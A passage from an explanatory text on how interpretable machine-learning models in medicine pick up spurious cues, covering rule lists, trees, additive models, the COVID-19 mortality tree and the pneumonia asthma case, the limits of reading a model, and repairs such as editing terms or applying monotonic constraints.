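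CN2 also requires each rule to pass a significance test, which compares the labels of the covered cases with what a random selection would give:

2 × Σ (observed count) × ln(observed count / expected count)

The rule IF cue THEN ill covers 425 ill and 75 healthy cases, where the expected counts are 250 of each. Clark and Niblett's test gives this rule a statistic of about 270, and anything above 6.6 passes at the 99% level. They designed the test to exclude patterns that arise by chance. A spurious cue passes because its pattern in the training data is not due to chance.

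The order of the rules can make a shortcut worse. If each rule may contain only one test, this method produces the following list from the example:

IF cue THEN ill, ELSE IF not A THEN healthy, ELSE IF not B THEN healthy, ELSE IF C THEN ill, ELSE healthy.

The list is right for 88.5% of patients, but for only 36.7% when the cue is right just 15% of the time. The depth-four tree, which uses the same four inputs, is right for 58.4% in that case. The list does worse because no later rule can overrule the first one. A patient for whom the cue is "yes" gets the prediction "ill" even if all three signs indicate good health. Longer rules would reduce this problem, since the first rule would then also require one or more signs.

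### Rescaling an input makes no difference

Each split in a tree tests whether an input is above some threshold. If a developer multiplies every value of the input by ten, the best threshold is also ten times larger, and the same patients go down each branch. Any transformation that keeps the values in the same order, such as taking logarithms of positive numbers, also leaves the splits of the training data unchanged.

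This protects trees from one failure of linear models. In the experiment by Puli and colleagues, a linear model relied on an enlarged cue even though another input gave the label exactly. On the same data, a greedy tree would split on the exact input first, because that split reduces the impurity to 0, compared with 0.18 for a split on the cue. The tree would then stop, because it would have classified every case correctly.

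When a spurious cue nearly duplicates a core feature, a linear model with a ridge penalty shares its weight between them. A tree of limited size tends to use whichever predicts slightly better and leave out the other, because each extra input uses up a split. This helps if the core feature predicts better. But if a hospital measures the core feature carelessly and records the cue precisely, the cue may replace it entirely.

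### Does searching for the best tree help?

Greedy programs never reconsider a split, but other programs search for the most accurate tree of a given size, usually by ruling out large groups of trees that cannot be the best. In the example, these programs would also choose trees that use the cue. The greedy search already finds trees with the highest possible accuracy, 85% at depth two and 91.2% at depth three, and every tree that matches them uses the cue. A better search only gets closer to the lowest training error, and aiming for low training error is what led to the shortcut.

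An exact search can help when core features matter only in combination. Suppose that patients are ill if they have exactly one of two antibodies, and healthy if they have both or neither. If each antibody is equally common, knowing about just one of them doesn't help predict illness, so splitting on it doesn't lower the impurity. A greedy tree therefore starts with the cue, and at depth two it is still right only 85% of the time. An exact search would find the tree that tests both antibodies and is always right.

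In *The development of Holte's 1R Classifier*, Nevill-Manning, Holmes and Witten (1995) consider it a problem that most practical learning algorithms often dismiss an input as irrelevant when it is highly relevant in combination with others.

An exact search returns the tree with the best score, but other trees that rely less on the cue may be almost as accurate.

### Boosted trees and additive models

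Gradient-boosted trees, such as those in the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, avoid the shortage of space by adding up hundreds of small trees. If every tree contains only one test, the result is an additive model, and in the example it gives the same answer as logistic regression. With each input coded as +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", the fully trained model is:

log-odds of illness = 1.73 × cue + 1.39 × (A + B + C)

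The cue no longer displaces any signs, but it still has the largest weight because it carries the most information. The model makes the same predictions as the depth-four tree, so its accuracy also falls from 92.0% to 58.4% when the cue reverses.

Training also learns the cue first. If each tree makes only a small correction, the early trees all split on the cue. Trees start splitting on the signs only once the cue's weight reaches about 0.35, and for some time after that the signs are too weak to overrule the cue even when all three disagree with it. If a developer stopped training during that time, the model's predictions would follow the cue alone.

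Many generalized additive models also build their curves from small trees, including the GA2M that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia records. A common method adds a small tree for each input in turn. This gives the cue no early advantage, but with enough training the weights in the example end up the same. When two inputs are nearly identical, taking turns lets both gain influence, as a ridge penalty does.

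Curves built from trees can also pick up cues that a straight line would miss. In the pneumonia data, for example, a single split can give the ambiguous zeros for blood urea nitrogen their own level of risk. A straight line treats 0 as a very low measurement, so its risk estimate there depends on the slope across all the other values.

This flexibility also makes overfitting easier. Xu, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning-based derivation and external validation of a tool to predict death*, trained models on 475 COVID-19 patients at the University of Washington. Boosted trees had an AUC of 1.0 on those patients but only 0.77 on patients from Tongji Hospital in Wuhan, where a penalized logistic regression scored 0.85. The boosted trees' drop was probably due to overfitting rather than a shortcut, because they also scored only 0.67 on held-back patients from Washington.

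### How far one input can go

Single inputs often predict well, as Holte (1993) found in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*. This makes the tendency to rely on a single input matter more. Holte's program, 1R, makes a rule from each input by predicting the most common label for each value or range of values. It then keeps the rule with the fewest errors on the training data. This rule is roughly a tree with one test, except that the test can have more than two results.

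Holte ran 1R on 16 datasets commonly used to compare learning programs. According to a 2002 review of the study, 1R was only a few percentage points less accurate on most of them than the pruned trees of C4, a leading tree program of the time.

The study shows that on many datasets a learner can get most of the available score from one input. If that input is a spurious cue, the core features can add only a few points to the test score, so a developer has little sign that anything is missing. The study doesn't show that any of these inputs was spurious, since a good medical test could also account for most of a model's accuracy. The datasets were standard benchmarks from before 1993, and newer data with thousands of weak inputs may behave differently.

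### The COVID-19 mortality tree

Early in the pandemic, Yan and colleagues published a small tree in *An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients* (2020). They had records of 375 patients from Tongji Hospital, 174 of whom had died. From more than 70 measurements they selected three blood tests. One was lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), an enzyme that leaks out of damaged tissue. The others were C-reactive protein (CRP), which rises with inflammation, and the percentage of white blood cells that are lymphocytes. The tree is short enough to write as a rule list:

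IF LDH is at least 365 THEN death, ELSE IF CRP is below 41.2 THEN survival, ELSE IF lymphocytes are above 14.7% THEN survival, ELSE death.

Yan and colleagues reported an accuracy of over 90%, including on 110 later patients, and said the tree could predict deaths about ten days ahead. Researchers in other countries soon tried the tree on their own patients. Chatterjee, Wilmink and colleagues (2022), in *Improving and Externally Validating Mortality Prediction Models for COVID-19*, brought together three of the datasets and compared the tree with a model that used only the patient's age.

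| | Wuhan | Netherlands | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who died | 154 of 344 | 61 of 305 | 42 of 116 |
| AUC of the tree | 0.868 | 0.633 | 0.552 |
| AUC of age alone | 0.833 | 0.775 | 0.645 |
| Median LDH among survivors | 251 | 314 | 389 |
| Median CRP among survivors | 19 | 66 | 136 |
| Median lymphocytes among survivors | 24% | 15% | 9% |

The tree did worse than age alone in both European groups. A tree that predicts only "death" or "survival" is at some disadvantage on AUC because it can't rank patients who get the same prediction, but it had the same disadvantage in Wuhan.

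The survivors' blood values show how the tree went wrong. A patient with typical values for a Wuhan survivor passes the first two tests easily. One with typical Dutch values fails the CRP test, and the tree predicts survival only because the lymphocyte percentage is just above the threshold. One with typical French values has an LDH above 365, so the tree predicts death at the first test. The French patients were in intensive care, where even those who recover are very ill. Their CRP and lymphocyte values were nearly the same whether they lived or died.

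Ko, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *An Artificial Intelligence Model to Predict the Mortality of COVID-19 Patients*, tested the tree on 106 patients in South Korea. It was right for only 36% of them, and it predicted death for 68 of the 104 survivors. It correctly predicted both deaths, but two deaths are far too few to judge it by, and predicting survival for everyone would have been right 98% of the time. Ko and colleagues also replaced missing blood values with the average from Wuhan, where nearly half the patients had died. If any Korean patients lacked one of the three tests, this may have added false alarms.

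Xu and colleagues cite another outside test, by Barish and colleagues, in which accuracy fell to between 40% and 50%. The tree did better on 120 patients in India. *Severity and mortality prediction models to triage Indian COVID-19 patients* reports that it predicted death or survival correctly for 88% of them, but predicted the severity of their illness correctly only 65% of the time.

One of several explanations researchers have offered for the failures is the timing of the blood samples. *Machine Learning Based Clinical Decision Support System for Early COVID-19 Mortality Prediction* points out that the original evaluation included many samples taken shortly before patients died or recovered. The tree's F-score was 0.97 one day before the outcome but 0.68 17 days before. A very high LDH the day before death may be a sign that the patient is already dying, which is of little use for a prediction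 at admission. The first Epic Sepsis Model had a similar flaw.

Another explanation is that three tests are too few. Ko and colleagues argue that the method used to select them can give different results from one run to the next, and that other blood tests also predict death. They trained their own models on patients from the same Wuhan hospital, using up to 28 blood tests from the first day in hospital, plus age and sex. A random forest was right for 84% of the Korean patients, and a combination of a random forest and a neural network for 92%. Either the extra inputs or the earlier samples could explain the improvement.

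Ferreira (2022), in *Time-to-event assessment for the discovery of the proper prognostic value*, suspects overfitting to a small sample. He also objects to treating death as a yes-or-no label when the data record how long each patient survived.

Fitting a new model to the same three tests did not fully solve the problem, so overfitted thresholds may not be the only cause. *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID-19-associated mortality* describes this new model, which was tried with Italian patients and also used age and sex. Its AUC was 0.91 on the patients it learned from and between 0.80 and 0.88 in a second group, but only 0.60 in a third. The new model could have overfitted too, but the result suggests that the usefulness of these tests varies between groups of patients.

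The COVID-19 tree is a less clear case of a shortcut than the horse classifier's source tag, because all three blood tests reflect how ill a patient is, and doctors would expect them to be related to death in any hospital. The exact relation between the values and the outcome did not carry over, because it depended on who was in the hospital and how close they were to death or recovery. Age, which the tree did not use, predicted death better than the tree in both European groups.

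## Does being able to read a model reveal its shortcuts?

Reading a model can expose a shortcut only if the cue is visible in the model and the reader knows enough to be suspicious of it. Doctors spotted the problem with the asthma rule by reading it, without testing it on new patients, because they knew that asthma was dangerous in pneumonia. The COVID-19 mortality tree takes a few seconds to read, but a doctor would probably have found nothing wrong with it, because its three blood tests all make medical sense. Researchers discovered its weakness only when they tested it on patients from other hospitals.

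### What people have found by reading

In the 2015 pneumonia model, asthma has its own graph, and even a reader with no medical training might find its effect odd. The terms for chronic lung disease and chest pain are just as visible. The team also had readable models in the 1990s, but nobody noticed those two patterns then, either because the older models didn't contain them or because people overlooked them.

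Reading a model can also expose faults in the data. The strange shape of the heart rate curve led Caruana and colleagues to discover the gap in the recorded rates. Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020), in *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, trained a GA2M to predict deaths in intensive care. After looking at its curves, they removed 157 implausible measurements from the data.

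Other details are harder to judge. In the pneumonia model, the risk of death jumps slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement at around 65 may have changed people's activity or health insurance, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. But the second jump could be an artefact of the model. If insurance explains the first jump, that jump might not occur in a country where insurance doesn't change at retirement. The graph can't show which explanation is right, and a reader who knew nothing about American health insurance would be unlikely to think of the insurance explanation.

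### An input can get weight without predicting anything

A linear model can give a large weight to an input that is unrelated to the label, even when the weights are the best possible, as Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) show in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. People who read a linear model usually assume that such an input is related to the label.

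Suppose a researcher wants to detect a brain signal with two sensors. The first sensor picks up the signal and interference from the heartbeat, while the second picks up only the heartbeat:

x₁ = signal + heartbeat

x₂ = heartbeat

x₁ − x₂ = signal

The best weights are 1 and −1. The second input has as much weight as the first, although it contains no information about the signal. It helps only by letting the model subtract the heartbeat. Statisticians call an input like this a *suppressor*.

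A suppressor can have a larger weight than the informative input. In another example from the same paper, the first input averages 1.5 in one class and −1.5 in the other, while the second averages 0 in both. The noise in the two inputs is correlated, so the second input helps cancel the noise in the first. The best classifier gives the second input twice the weight of the first, which raises the correlation between its output and the label from 0.83 to 0.92.

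Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a medical case: a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that a healthy person's blood pressure is 100 plus half their age, and that the disease adds 20. A reading of 140 then means illness at age 40 but good health at 80. The following score separates the two groups perfectly:

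score = blood pressure − 0.5 × age − 100

A model for detecting illness might subtract the blood pressure expected at a patient's age from the measured value, giving a score of 20 for everyone who is ill and 0 for everyone who is healthy. The negative weight on age makes old age look protective, much as the pneumonia models made asthma look protective. A reviewer might delete age as a shortcut, but the model would then confuse healthy 80-year-olds with sick 40-year-olds. The age weight would cause errors only where blood pressure changes differently with age.

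Suppression could also explain part of the negative term for chronic lung disease in the pneumonia model. People with chronic lung disease can have abnormal blood levels of oxygen and carbon dioxide even when they don't have pneumonia, and the model uses both measurements. The negative term could partly correct for those abnormal levels. Suppression can't fully explain the asthma pattern, because the rule learner's rule used asthma alone and had no other input to correct.

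One way to detect a suppressor is to measure how each input varies with the model's prediction ŷ:

aᵢ = Cov(xᵢ, ŷ) / Var(ŷ)

In the two-sensor example, this gives 1 for the first sensor and 0 for the second, as long as the heartbeat is unrelated to the signal. In *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to additive models with a method called PatternGAM. They applied it to a model that predicts deaths from hospital records and found that the model used some inputs that were uninformative on their own, and used others in the opposite direction to their individual association with death. The model also made little use of some inputs that predicted death on their own.

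This check can prevent false alarms, but it doesn't identify shortcuts. Asthma is associated with survival in the pneumonia records, and portable X-ray machines are associated with pneumonia in the invented hospital, so both would pass. To judge a weight, a reader has to know how the inputs affect one another as well as how each relates to the label.

### Reading every weight as an effect

Medical papers often describe their patients in Table 1 and list the results of a regression in Table 2. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, warn against reading every weight in the second table as the effect of that input on the outcome. They give the example of a study of whether HIV infection causes strokes:

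log-odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁ × HIV + β₂ × smoking + β₃ × age

They assume that age affects smoking, and that age and smoking both affect the risks of HIV infection and stroke. The three weights then have different meanings:

| Weight | Meaning if nothing relevant is missing | Meaning if an unmeasured factor affects smoking and stroke |
|---|---|---|
| HIV | The whole effect of HIV | The whole effect of HIV |
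| Smoking | The effect of smoking, except through HIV | A mixture of smoking's effect and the unmeasured factor's |
| Age | The effect of age, except through smoking and HIV | Also distorted by the unmeasured factor |

The age weight is distorted in the least obvious way. The regression compares people of different ages who smoke the same amount. If young people rarely smoke, a young smoker is more likely than an old one to have the unmeasured factor that leads people to smoke. Age is therefore related to that factor among people who smoke the same amount, even if it isn't in the population as a whole.

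*Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that a single regression adjusts every variable for the same set of other variables, although different variables may need different adjustments. A model built only for prediction doesn't need weights that measure effects. But reviewers often look for shortcuts by checking whether each weight has the sign they would expect from cause and effect, and that check can mislead them when the variable needs different adjustments from those in the model.

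In the invented asthma example, the logistic regression gives asthma a weight of −0.55 when asthma is the only input. If a developer adds intensive care as a second input and refits the model to the same 2,000 patients, the asthma weight becomes +0.46. A doctor would probably object to the first model and accept the second.

The second model could still lead the hospital to send asthmatics home. If the hospital entered the care each patient would normally get, it would enter 90% of asthmatics as intensive-care patients, and the model would give them a risk of about 5%. The low prediction would now come from the intensive-care weight, which looks sensible because intensive care saves lives. A reader would have to notice that the prediction depends on care that patients won't receive at home.

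Caruana and colleagues similarly warn that the curves in their own graphs would change if they added or removed other inputs and retrained the model.

### Equally accurate models can look different

Different training methods can produce different curves from the same inputs and data. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of fitting additive models on ten datasets. Four of the methods had average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866, so accuracy gave almost no reason to prefer one over another.

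The COMPAS dataset records whether 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida reoffended. A model made of smooth curves showed a strong effect of race, while one made of small trees showed almost none, even though their AUCs were nearly equal (0.743 and 0.745).

The second model got its result by always adding the next tree to whichever input reduced the error most. Inputs related to race could then account for much of race's predictive value before the program split on race itself. When Chang and colleagues made the program cycle through the inputs instead, the resulting model had an AUC of 0.743 and showed a much larger effect of race.

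A flat curve for race therefore doesn't mean that predictions are unrelated to race. The same problem can hide a shortcut. If the invented hospital recorded both the type of X-ray machine and the room where staff took the X-ray, a model could give all the weight to the room, and someone who checked only the weight for machine type would miss the shortcut.

In the extreme case of two identical inputs, the data cannot determine either curve. Adding any shape to one curve and subtracting it from the other leaves every prediction unchanged:

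f₁(x) + f₂(x) = [f₁(x) + h(x)] + [f₂(x) − h(x)]

Different sets of curves in an additive model can fit the data equally well, so one input's curve could rise steeply while another's falls, even if neither input matters. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) discuss several problems of this kind in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, and argue for restraint in calling such models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical uses.

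Hegselmann and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in their intensive-care model. It had separate curves for the total score on a standard consciousness scale and for its components. A reader had to add up all of these curves to find out how consciousness affected a prediction.

Chang and colleagues prefer methods that spread the weight over many inputs, because these methods make hidden bias easier to find. But readers then have more curves to check. They also need to know which inputs can stand in for one another, and someone unfamiliar with the data may not know this.

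### Jumps in risk

A reader can find signs of some cues without knowing much about medicine. In one set of intensive-care records that Chang and colleagues studied, many patients had no value for the PF ratio, which measures how well oxygen passes from the lungs into the blood. Doctors usually don't measure it in healthier patients. Whoever prepared the data had replaced the missing values with the average, 332, so a large group of low-risk patients had exactly that value.

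Two of the additive models showed a sharp drop in risk at a PF ratio of 332. A third, made of smooth curves, couldn't represent such a narrow drop and underestimated the risk over a wide range around 332. Its AUC was 0.828, compared with 0.834 for the other two. A reader of the smooth model would have had little reason to suspect a problem, while a reader of either of the others could have noticed the drop and traced it to the missing values by checking the average PF ratio, even without knowing what a PF ratio was.

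Hegselmann and colleagues coded missing values as −1 and plotted them separately on each graph, so a reader could see whether the absence of a test lowered the predicted risk.

In the same records that contained the PF ratios, the tree-based models showed dips in the risk of death at systolic blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues say doctors use these values as treatment thresholds. Patients just above a threshold would get more aggressive care than those just below it, so the dips may be another case of confounding by treatment.

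Another of their experiments weakens this evidence. They replaced the real outcomes with simulated ones in which risk changed smoothly with blood pressure, but the tree-based models still showed a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. At least two of the three features could therefore come partly from how these models learn. Treatment records would be better evidence because they could show whether care changes at those values.

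*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025) turns the search for signs of treatment into a general method. It fits additive models to a 1989 database of pneumonia patients and looks for sudden jumps in risk and for ranges where risk falls even though the measurement is getting worse.

The risk of death changes abruptly at certain levels of blood urea nitrogen. The paper argues that the risk without treatment would probably rise smoothly, so the jumps suggest doctors treat patients differently at different levels. Anyone could spot a jump at a round number and ask about it, but it takes a doctor to say what treatment starts there.

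This method could not have found the asthma problem. Asthma is a yes-or-no input, so its graph has only two points and can't contain an unexpected jump. The method could also miss the effect of a treatment that doctors increase gradually as a measurement gets worse, because the curve might bend without a jump.

### A model with 4,456 terms

The second model in the 2015 paper by Caruana and colleagues is a readable but very large model, a GA2M with 4,456 terms. It predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days of leaving, as 8.91% did. The researchers trained it on 195,901 patients with 3,956 inputs each, including laboratory results, summaries of doctors' notes and details of earlier stays.

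The model's AUC was 0.783, about the same as a large collection of boosted trees and better than logistic regression's 0.752. A person could read any single term, but reading all of them at one minute each would take 74 hours. Caruana and colleagues instead looked at the predictions for three patients and printed the six terms that raised each patient's risk the most.

| Patient | Predicted chance of return | What the six terms were about |
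|---|---|---|
| First | 93.3% | Four counts of hospital stays, an antibiotic and a heart drug |
| Second | 92.6% | Six drugs that suggest intensive cancer treatment |
| Third | 8.7% | Tumours, a sedative, a blood test and outpatient visits |

The explanations seem medically reasonable, but they cover only part of each prediction. Going from the average risk to about 93% takes nearly five points in log-odds. For each of the first two patients, the six terms add only about 1.5 points, less than a third of that.

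This selection also leaves out any term that lowers risk, as the asthma term did in the pneumonia model, so a reader who saw only a patient's six largest increases would miss such a cue. Caruana and colleagues' full ordering puts these terms at the other end of the list, and a reader would have to look there too. They estimate that often fewer than 100 terms matter for any one patient. A reader could review that many terms for one patient, but not for each of 100,000 patients.

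Readers also need specialist knowledge to interpret some curves. A few recent outpatient visits raise the predicted risk of returning to hospital, while 100 to 200 visits in a year lower it. Caruana and colleagues explain that many of these frequent visitors are on dialysis and come to the hospital once or twice a week, so doctors see them regularly. A reader who didn't know about dialysis might notice that the curve changes direction but could not judge whether it would do so at another hospital.

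Developers can keep a model small enough to review, but it loses some accuracy. Hegselmann and colleagues built an intensive-care GA2M with 714 inputs that had an AUC of 0.872. They cut it to 34 inputs and 34 pairs of inputs so that doctors could check it in a reasonable time, and the AUC fell to 0.850.

### Do people notice what they can see?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, 2018) reports randomized experiments with 3,800 participants that tested whether seeing how a model works helps people use it. The models all made the same predictions but varied in their number of inputs, and only some participants could see how the model combined the inputs.

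People who could see inside a model with few inputs were better at anticipating its predictions, but no better at following them when doing so would have helped. Participants who could see inside the model were also worse at noticing and correcting a sizable mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

The experiments were large and preregistered, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. But noticing that one prediction is badly wrong is different from noticing that a model relies on an unsuitable input. The result is more relevant to staff who use a model every day than to a team that has time to review each weight before deployment.

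*Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) studied how data scientists use two tools for examining models. One fits and displays additive models, and the other, SHAP, divides a model's prediction into contributions from its inputs. The researchers interviewed six people to find out what problems commonly arise in their work, then watched 11 data scientists try to use the tools to uncover such problems. They also surveyed 197 people.

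The results of *Interpreting Interpretability* indicate that data scientists tend to trust interpretability tools too much, according to a summary by Jude (2020). This matters for shortcuts because a data scientist may understand exactly how a graph works without knowing whether asthma should raise or lower the risk. A clear graph could make an unsuitable model more convincing.

Doctors have the medical knowledge, so Hegselmann and colleagues asked 12 of them at a German university hospital to review parts of the intensive-care model. After a ten-minute video, each doctor looked at eight graphs, four showing the effect of a single input and four showing the joint effect of a pair. The researchers had chosen the graphs so that four agreed with medical knowledge and four contradicted it.

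The doctors answered 83% of yes-or-no questions about the graphs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They typically said they were certain they understood the graphs. Specialists did best, with 89%, and doctors still in training got 78%.

The researchers then asked the doctors which graphs they would keep in the model. The doctors' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.01, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Specialists agreed no more than the rest, even though they had read the graphs most accurately. If most of the doctors had kept the four plausible graphs and rejected the other four, agreement would have been high, so as a group they did not reliably separate the two kinds.

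Hegselmann and colleagues think the doctors applied different standards. Some kept only graphs that matched their medical knowledge, while others kept many and would have treated the model's predictions with caution. The study was small, and a real review might be stricter because the doctors' choices would affect patients. Contradicting medical knowledge is also only a rough sign of a spurious cue, and the researchers found it hard to tell whether some of the graphs for pairs of features contradicted it. Still, a hospital could have ended up with a very different model depending on which of these doctors reviewed it.

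## How can the reliance be removed, and what does that cost?

### Editing the asthma term

The easiest remedy is to change only the suspect part of a finished model. Caruana and colleagues point out that an editor could change the negative asthma weight in the 1990s logistic regression to zero or a positive number. In the 2015 GA2M, an editor can delete the asthma graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

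The neural networks had no asthma weight to change, so repairing them meant changing the data and retraining. The team could have left asthmatics out of the training data, after which a network would predict the same risk for an asthmatic as for anyone else with the same findings. It could also have removed asthma from the inputs, or recorded every asthmatic as having died so that a network would recommend admitting them all. Caruana and colleagues note that this last repair conflates receiving care with dying. The network's output for an asthmatic would no longer be a risk of death.

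In *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), researchers and a physician edited a GAM trained on the same 14,199 records, using GAM Changer, a program for redrawing a model's curves on screen. They deleted the effect of asthma and called the edit conservative, since asthma may warrant an increase in predicted risk. They give no accuracy figure for this edit. They also flattened a sharp drop in the risk curve after age 100, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004. That is two patients in a sample of 5,000, both survivors who the edited model predicted would die.

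Measured accuracy is a poor guide to whether an edit is worth making. The records come from hospitals where asthmatics died less often, so correcting the asthma term will usually lower the accuracy measured on them.

Deleting the term may also be too small a correction. In the invented asthma example, the model then predicts the average risk of about 8.7% for everyone, but 20% of the asthmatics under ordinary care died. The right weight for an admission decision in that example is +0.56. A developer can't calculate that weight from records that leave out treatment, so somebody has to guess it.

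Editors sometimes disagree about whether to change a curve. Seven data scientists tried GAM Changer on a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay a loan. The model gave people with almost no debt a lower chance of repaying than people with a little. Five of the seven thought this made sense, because people without debt may have little experience with loans. Two of those five flattened the curve anyway, one kept it, and one wanted to ask a finance expert first. Another worry was that "anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want".

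### Deleting an input and training again

Caruana and colleagues centre each graph so that its average effect over the training patients is zero. Deleting a graph therefore doesn't raise or lower predictions on average, but it can make them less accurate, because training set the other weights with that graph's term in the model.

The earlier example with a core feature X₁ and a cue X₂ shows the size of the problem. The best weights were 1/2 and 1/2, with an error of 0.5. If a developer sets the cue's weight to zero and changes nothing else, the prediction is X₁/2, and the error is:

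Var(Y − X₁/2) = Var(X₁/2 + noise) = 1/4 + 1 = 1.25

Retraining on X₁ alone raises its weight to 1 and lowers the error to 1.0.

Retraining has a danger of its own if the data contain a *proxy*, an input that carries much of the same information as the cue. If X₂ is the number of tests doctors order, the proxy might be the laboratory's bill:

X₃ = X₂ + noise (variance 1)

While X₂ is in the model, X₃ adds nothing and gets a weight of zero. Once the developer drops X₂ and retrains, X₃ becomes the best remaining source of information about the noise in Y. X₃ contains that noise, which has variance 1, plus other noise with a total variance of 2, so the weight on X₃ rises to 1/(1 + 2) = 1/3.

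| Repair | Weights on X₁, X₂ and X₃ | Error while the cue's link holds | Error if the link reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| Set the weight on X₂ to zero | 1/2, 0, 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Drop X₂ and retrain | 2/3, none, 1/3 | 0.67 | 2.44 |
| Drop X₂ and X₃ and retrain | 1, none, none | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Dropping only X₂ gives the best test score of the three repairs but protects least. In *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, slides from a 2022 talk, Caruana advises developers to keep suspect inputs in the model during training, let the model become as biased as it can, and only then delete or edit the terms for those inputs. This works in this example because X₂ absorbs all of the reliance and leaves none for X₃, but the error is 1.25 instead of 1.0.

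Dropping both inputs would be even better, but nobody can list every proxy in real records. The pneumonia data include wheezing and chronic lung disease, and a retrained model could rely on either instead of asthma. Caruana's advice is also less reliable with training methods that spread weight over similar inputs, because deleting one term leaves part of the reliance in the others.

### Race in a birth calculator

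In 2021, developers published a new version of a calculator that many American obstetricians use, replacing a disputed input, race and ethnicity, with chronic hypertension. The calculator estimates the chance that a woman who has had a caesarean section will succeed if she attempts a vaginal birth. With the disputed input, the 2007 version, a logistic regression, gave Black and Hispanic women a 15–18% lower likelihood of success than White women, according to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*.

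The change barely affected overall accuracy. In the developers' data, the AUC was about 0.75 with or without race. *Validation of the Revised Maternal-Fetal Medicine Units Network Vaginal Birth after Cesarean* (Syed, McFadden and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 457 patients at one hospital. The old version had an AUC of 0.74 and the new one 0.75, a difference well within chance, and the new version's predictions agreed better with the observed success rates. Only about 37 of the patients were Black, though, so the study can't show much about accuracy for that group. Coots, Linn and colleagues point out in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* that the developers didn't report accuracy by race either.

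An unchanged AUC could mean that race added little to the prediction beyond the other inputs, or that inputs such as hypertension and weight took over its role, as X₃ did in the example above. The overall AUC cannot distinguish between these explanations.

People also disagree about whether race was a spurious cue. Consumer Reports says the study behind the calculator found that marriage and private health insurance were also associated with success, but the developers left those out and kept race. It quotes the physician Darshali Vyas, who attributes White women's better odds to the effects of systemic racism, such as unequal income and access to care. If that is right, race is a proxy for circumstances that vary from place to place and could change.

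Coots and colleagues agree that race probably captures unrecorded factors such as income, education and access to care. They object to judging a calculator by whether it recommends vaginal birth equally often in every group, which they say can harm women in all groups if the groups' actual chances of success differ. Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2023), in *Using measures of race to make clinical predictions*, go further and show that patients of all races benefit when doctors consider race along with other information, if the aim is to maximize patients' total welfare. That result depends on the predictions being right for the doctor's own patients, and they may not be if the model relies on a spurious cue.

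How doctors use the score also matters. For *Automating Racism*, researchers interviewed clinicians and patients at four sites and recorded 14 prenatal visits while the old version was in use. Clinicians who used strict cutoffs steered low-scoring Black and Hispanic patients toward another caesarean.

Hikade, Nichols and Ahrens (2025), in *Trends Before and After the Removal of Race and Ethnicity*, found no change after the new version was introduced in how often American women attempted or achieved a vaginal birth, either overall or in any of the four largest racial and ethnic groups. Among Black women who tried, 67.0% succeeded, compared with 77.2% of White women. The calculator may have had less influence on decisions nationally than the interviews suggest, or many clinicians may have kept advising patients as before.

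A conference abstract by McNealey, Steimle and Garcia, *Race-Neutral Risk Calculator Still Disadvantages Black Patients*, suggests the new version could even disadvantage the patients it was meant to help. They applied both versions to 451 patients at an Atlanta hospital, 85% of them Black. With a 60% cutoff, the new version switched 118 of 282 patients from attempting a vaginal birth to having a caesarean, and only 8 of 169 the other way. This seems to conflict with Syed and colleagues' finding that the old version gave more Black patients low scores, and a short abstract about one hospital isn't enough to resolve the conflict.

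### Curves that can only rise

Developers can also build knowledge into a model from the start, often by requiring a curve to be *monotonic*, meaning that it never falls (or never rises) as the input increases. Caruana's slides recommend imposing this after training instead, with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, which replaces neighbouring values that are out of order with their average. Suppose four equally large age groups have risk scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. The algorithm changes the middle two, which are out of order, to 0.35. No other sequence that never falls is closer to the original in squared distance.

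Because the algorithm changes so little, it can preserve useful detail. The GAM Changer researchers also edited a sepsis model for children, in which the risk was nearly flat over a range of fast breathing rates. The physician wanted to keep that plateau because such rates are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who probably don't need treatment for sepsis. Making the curve monotonic preserved the plateau, which a straight line would have removed.

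A monotonic constraint works against cues that point in a medically implausible direction. In the invented asthma example, requiring that asthma not lower the risk gives patients with and without asthma the same average risk of 8.7%. Deleting the asthma term gives the same result, so the constraint removes the false protective effect but doesn't reveal the danger of asthma. The constraint has no effect on a cue that points in the expected direction, such as the portable X-ray machine.

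Removing the dips in a curve loses little accuracy if they were noise, and may even improve it. One of the seven data scientists said that enforcing monotonic curves and removing small bumps had made models more accurate in use. The loss is larger if the true relation changes direction. Another participant expected insurance claims to be high for both the young and the old, which requires a curve that falls and then rises with age.

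### A penalty that favours accepted risk factors

Ridge regression splits weight between a core feature and a cue that nearly duplicates it. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Credible Models*, designed a penalty that gives the weight to the core feature instead, provided that experts have marked it as a known risk factor. For one known input with weight k and one other input with weight u, the penalty is:

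|u| + √(u² + k²)

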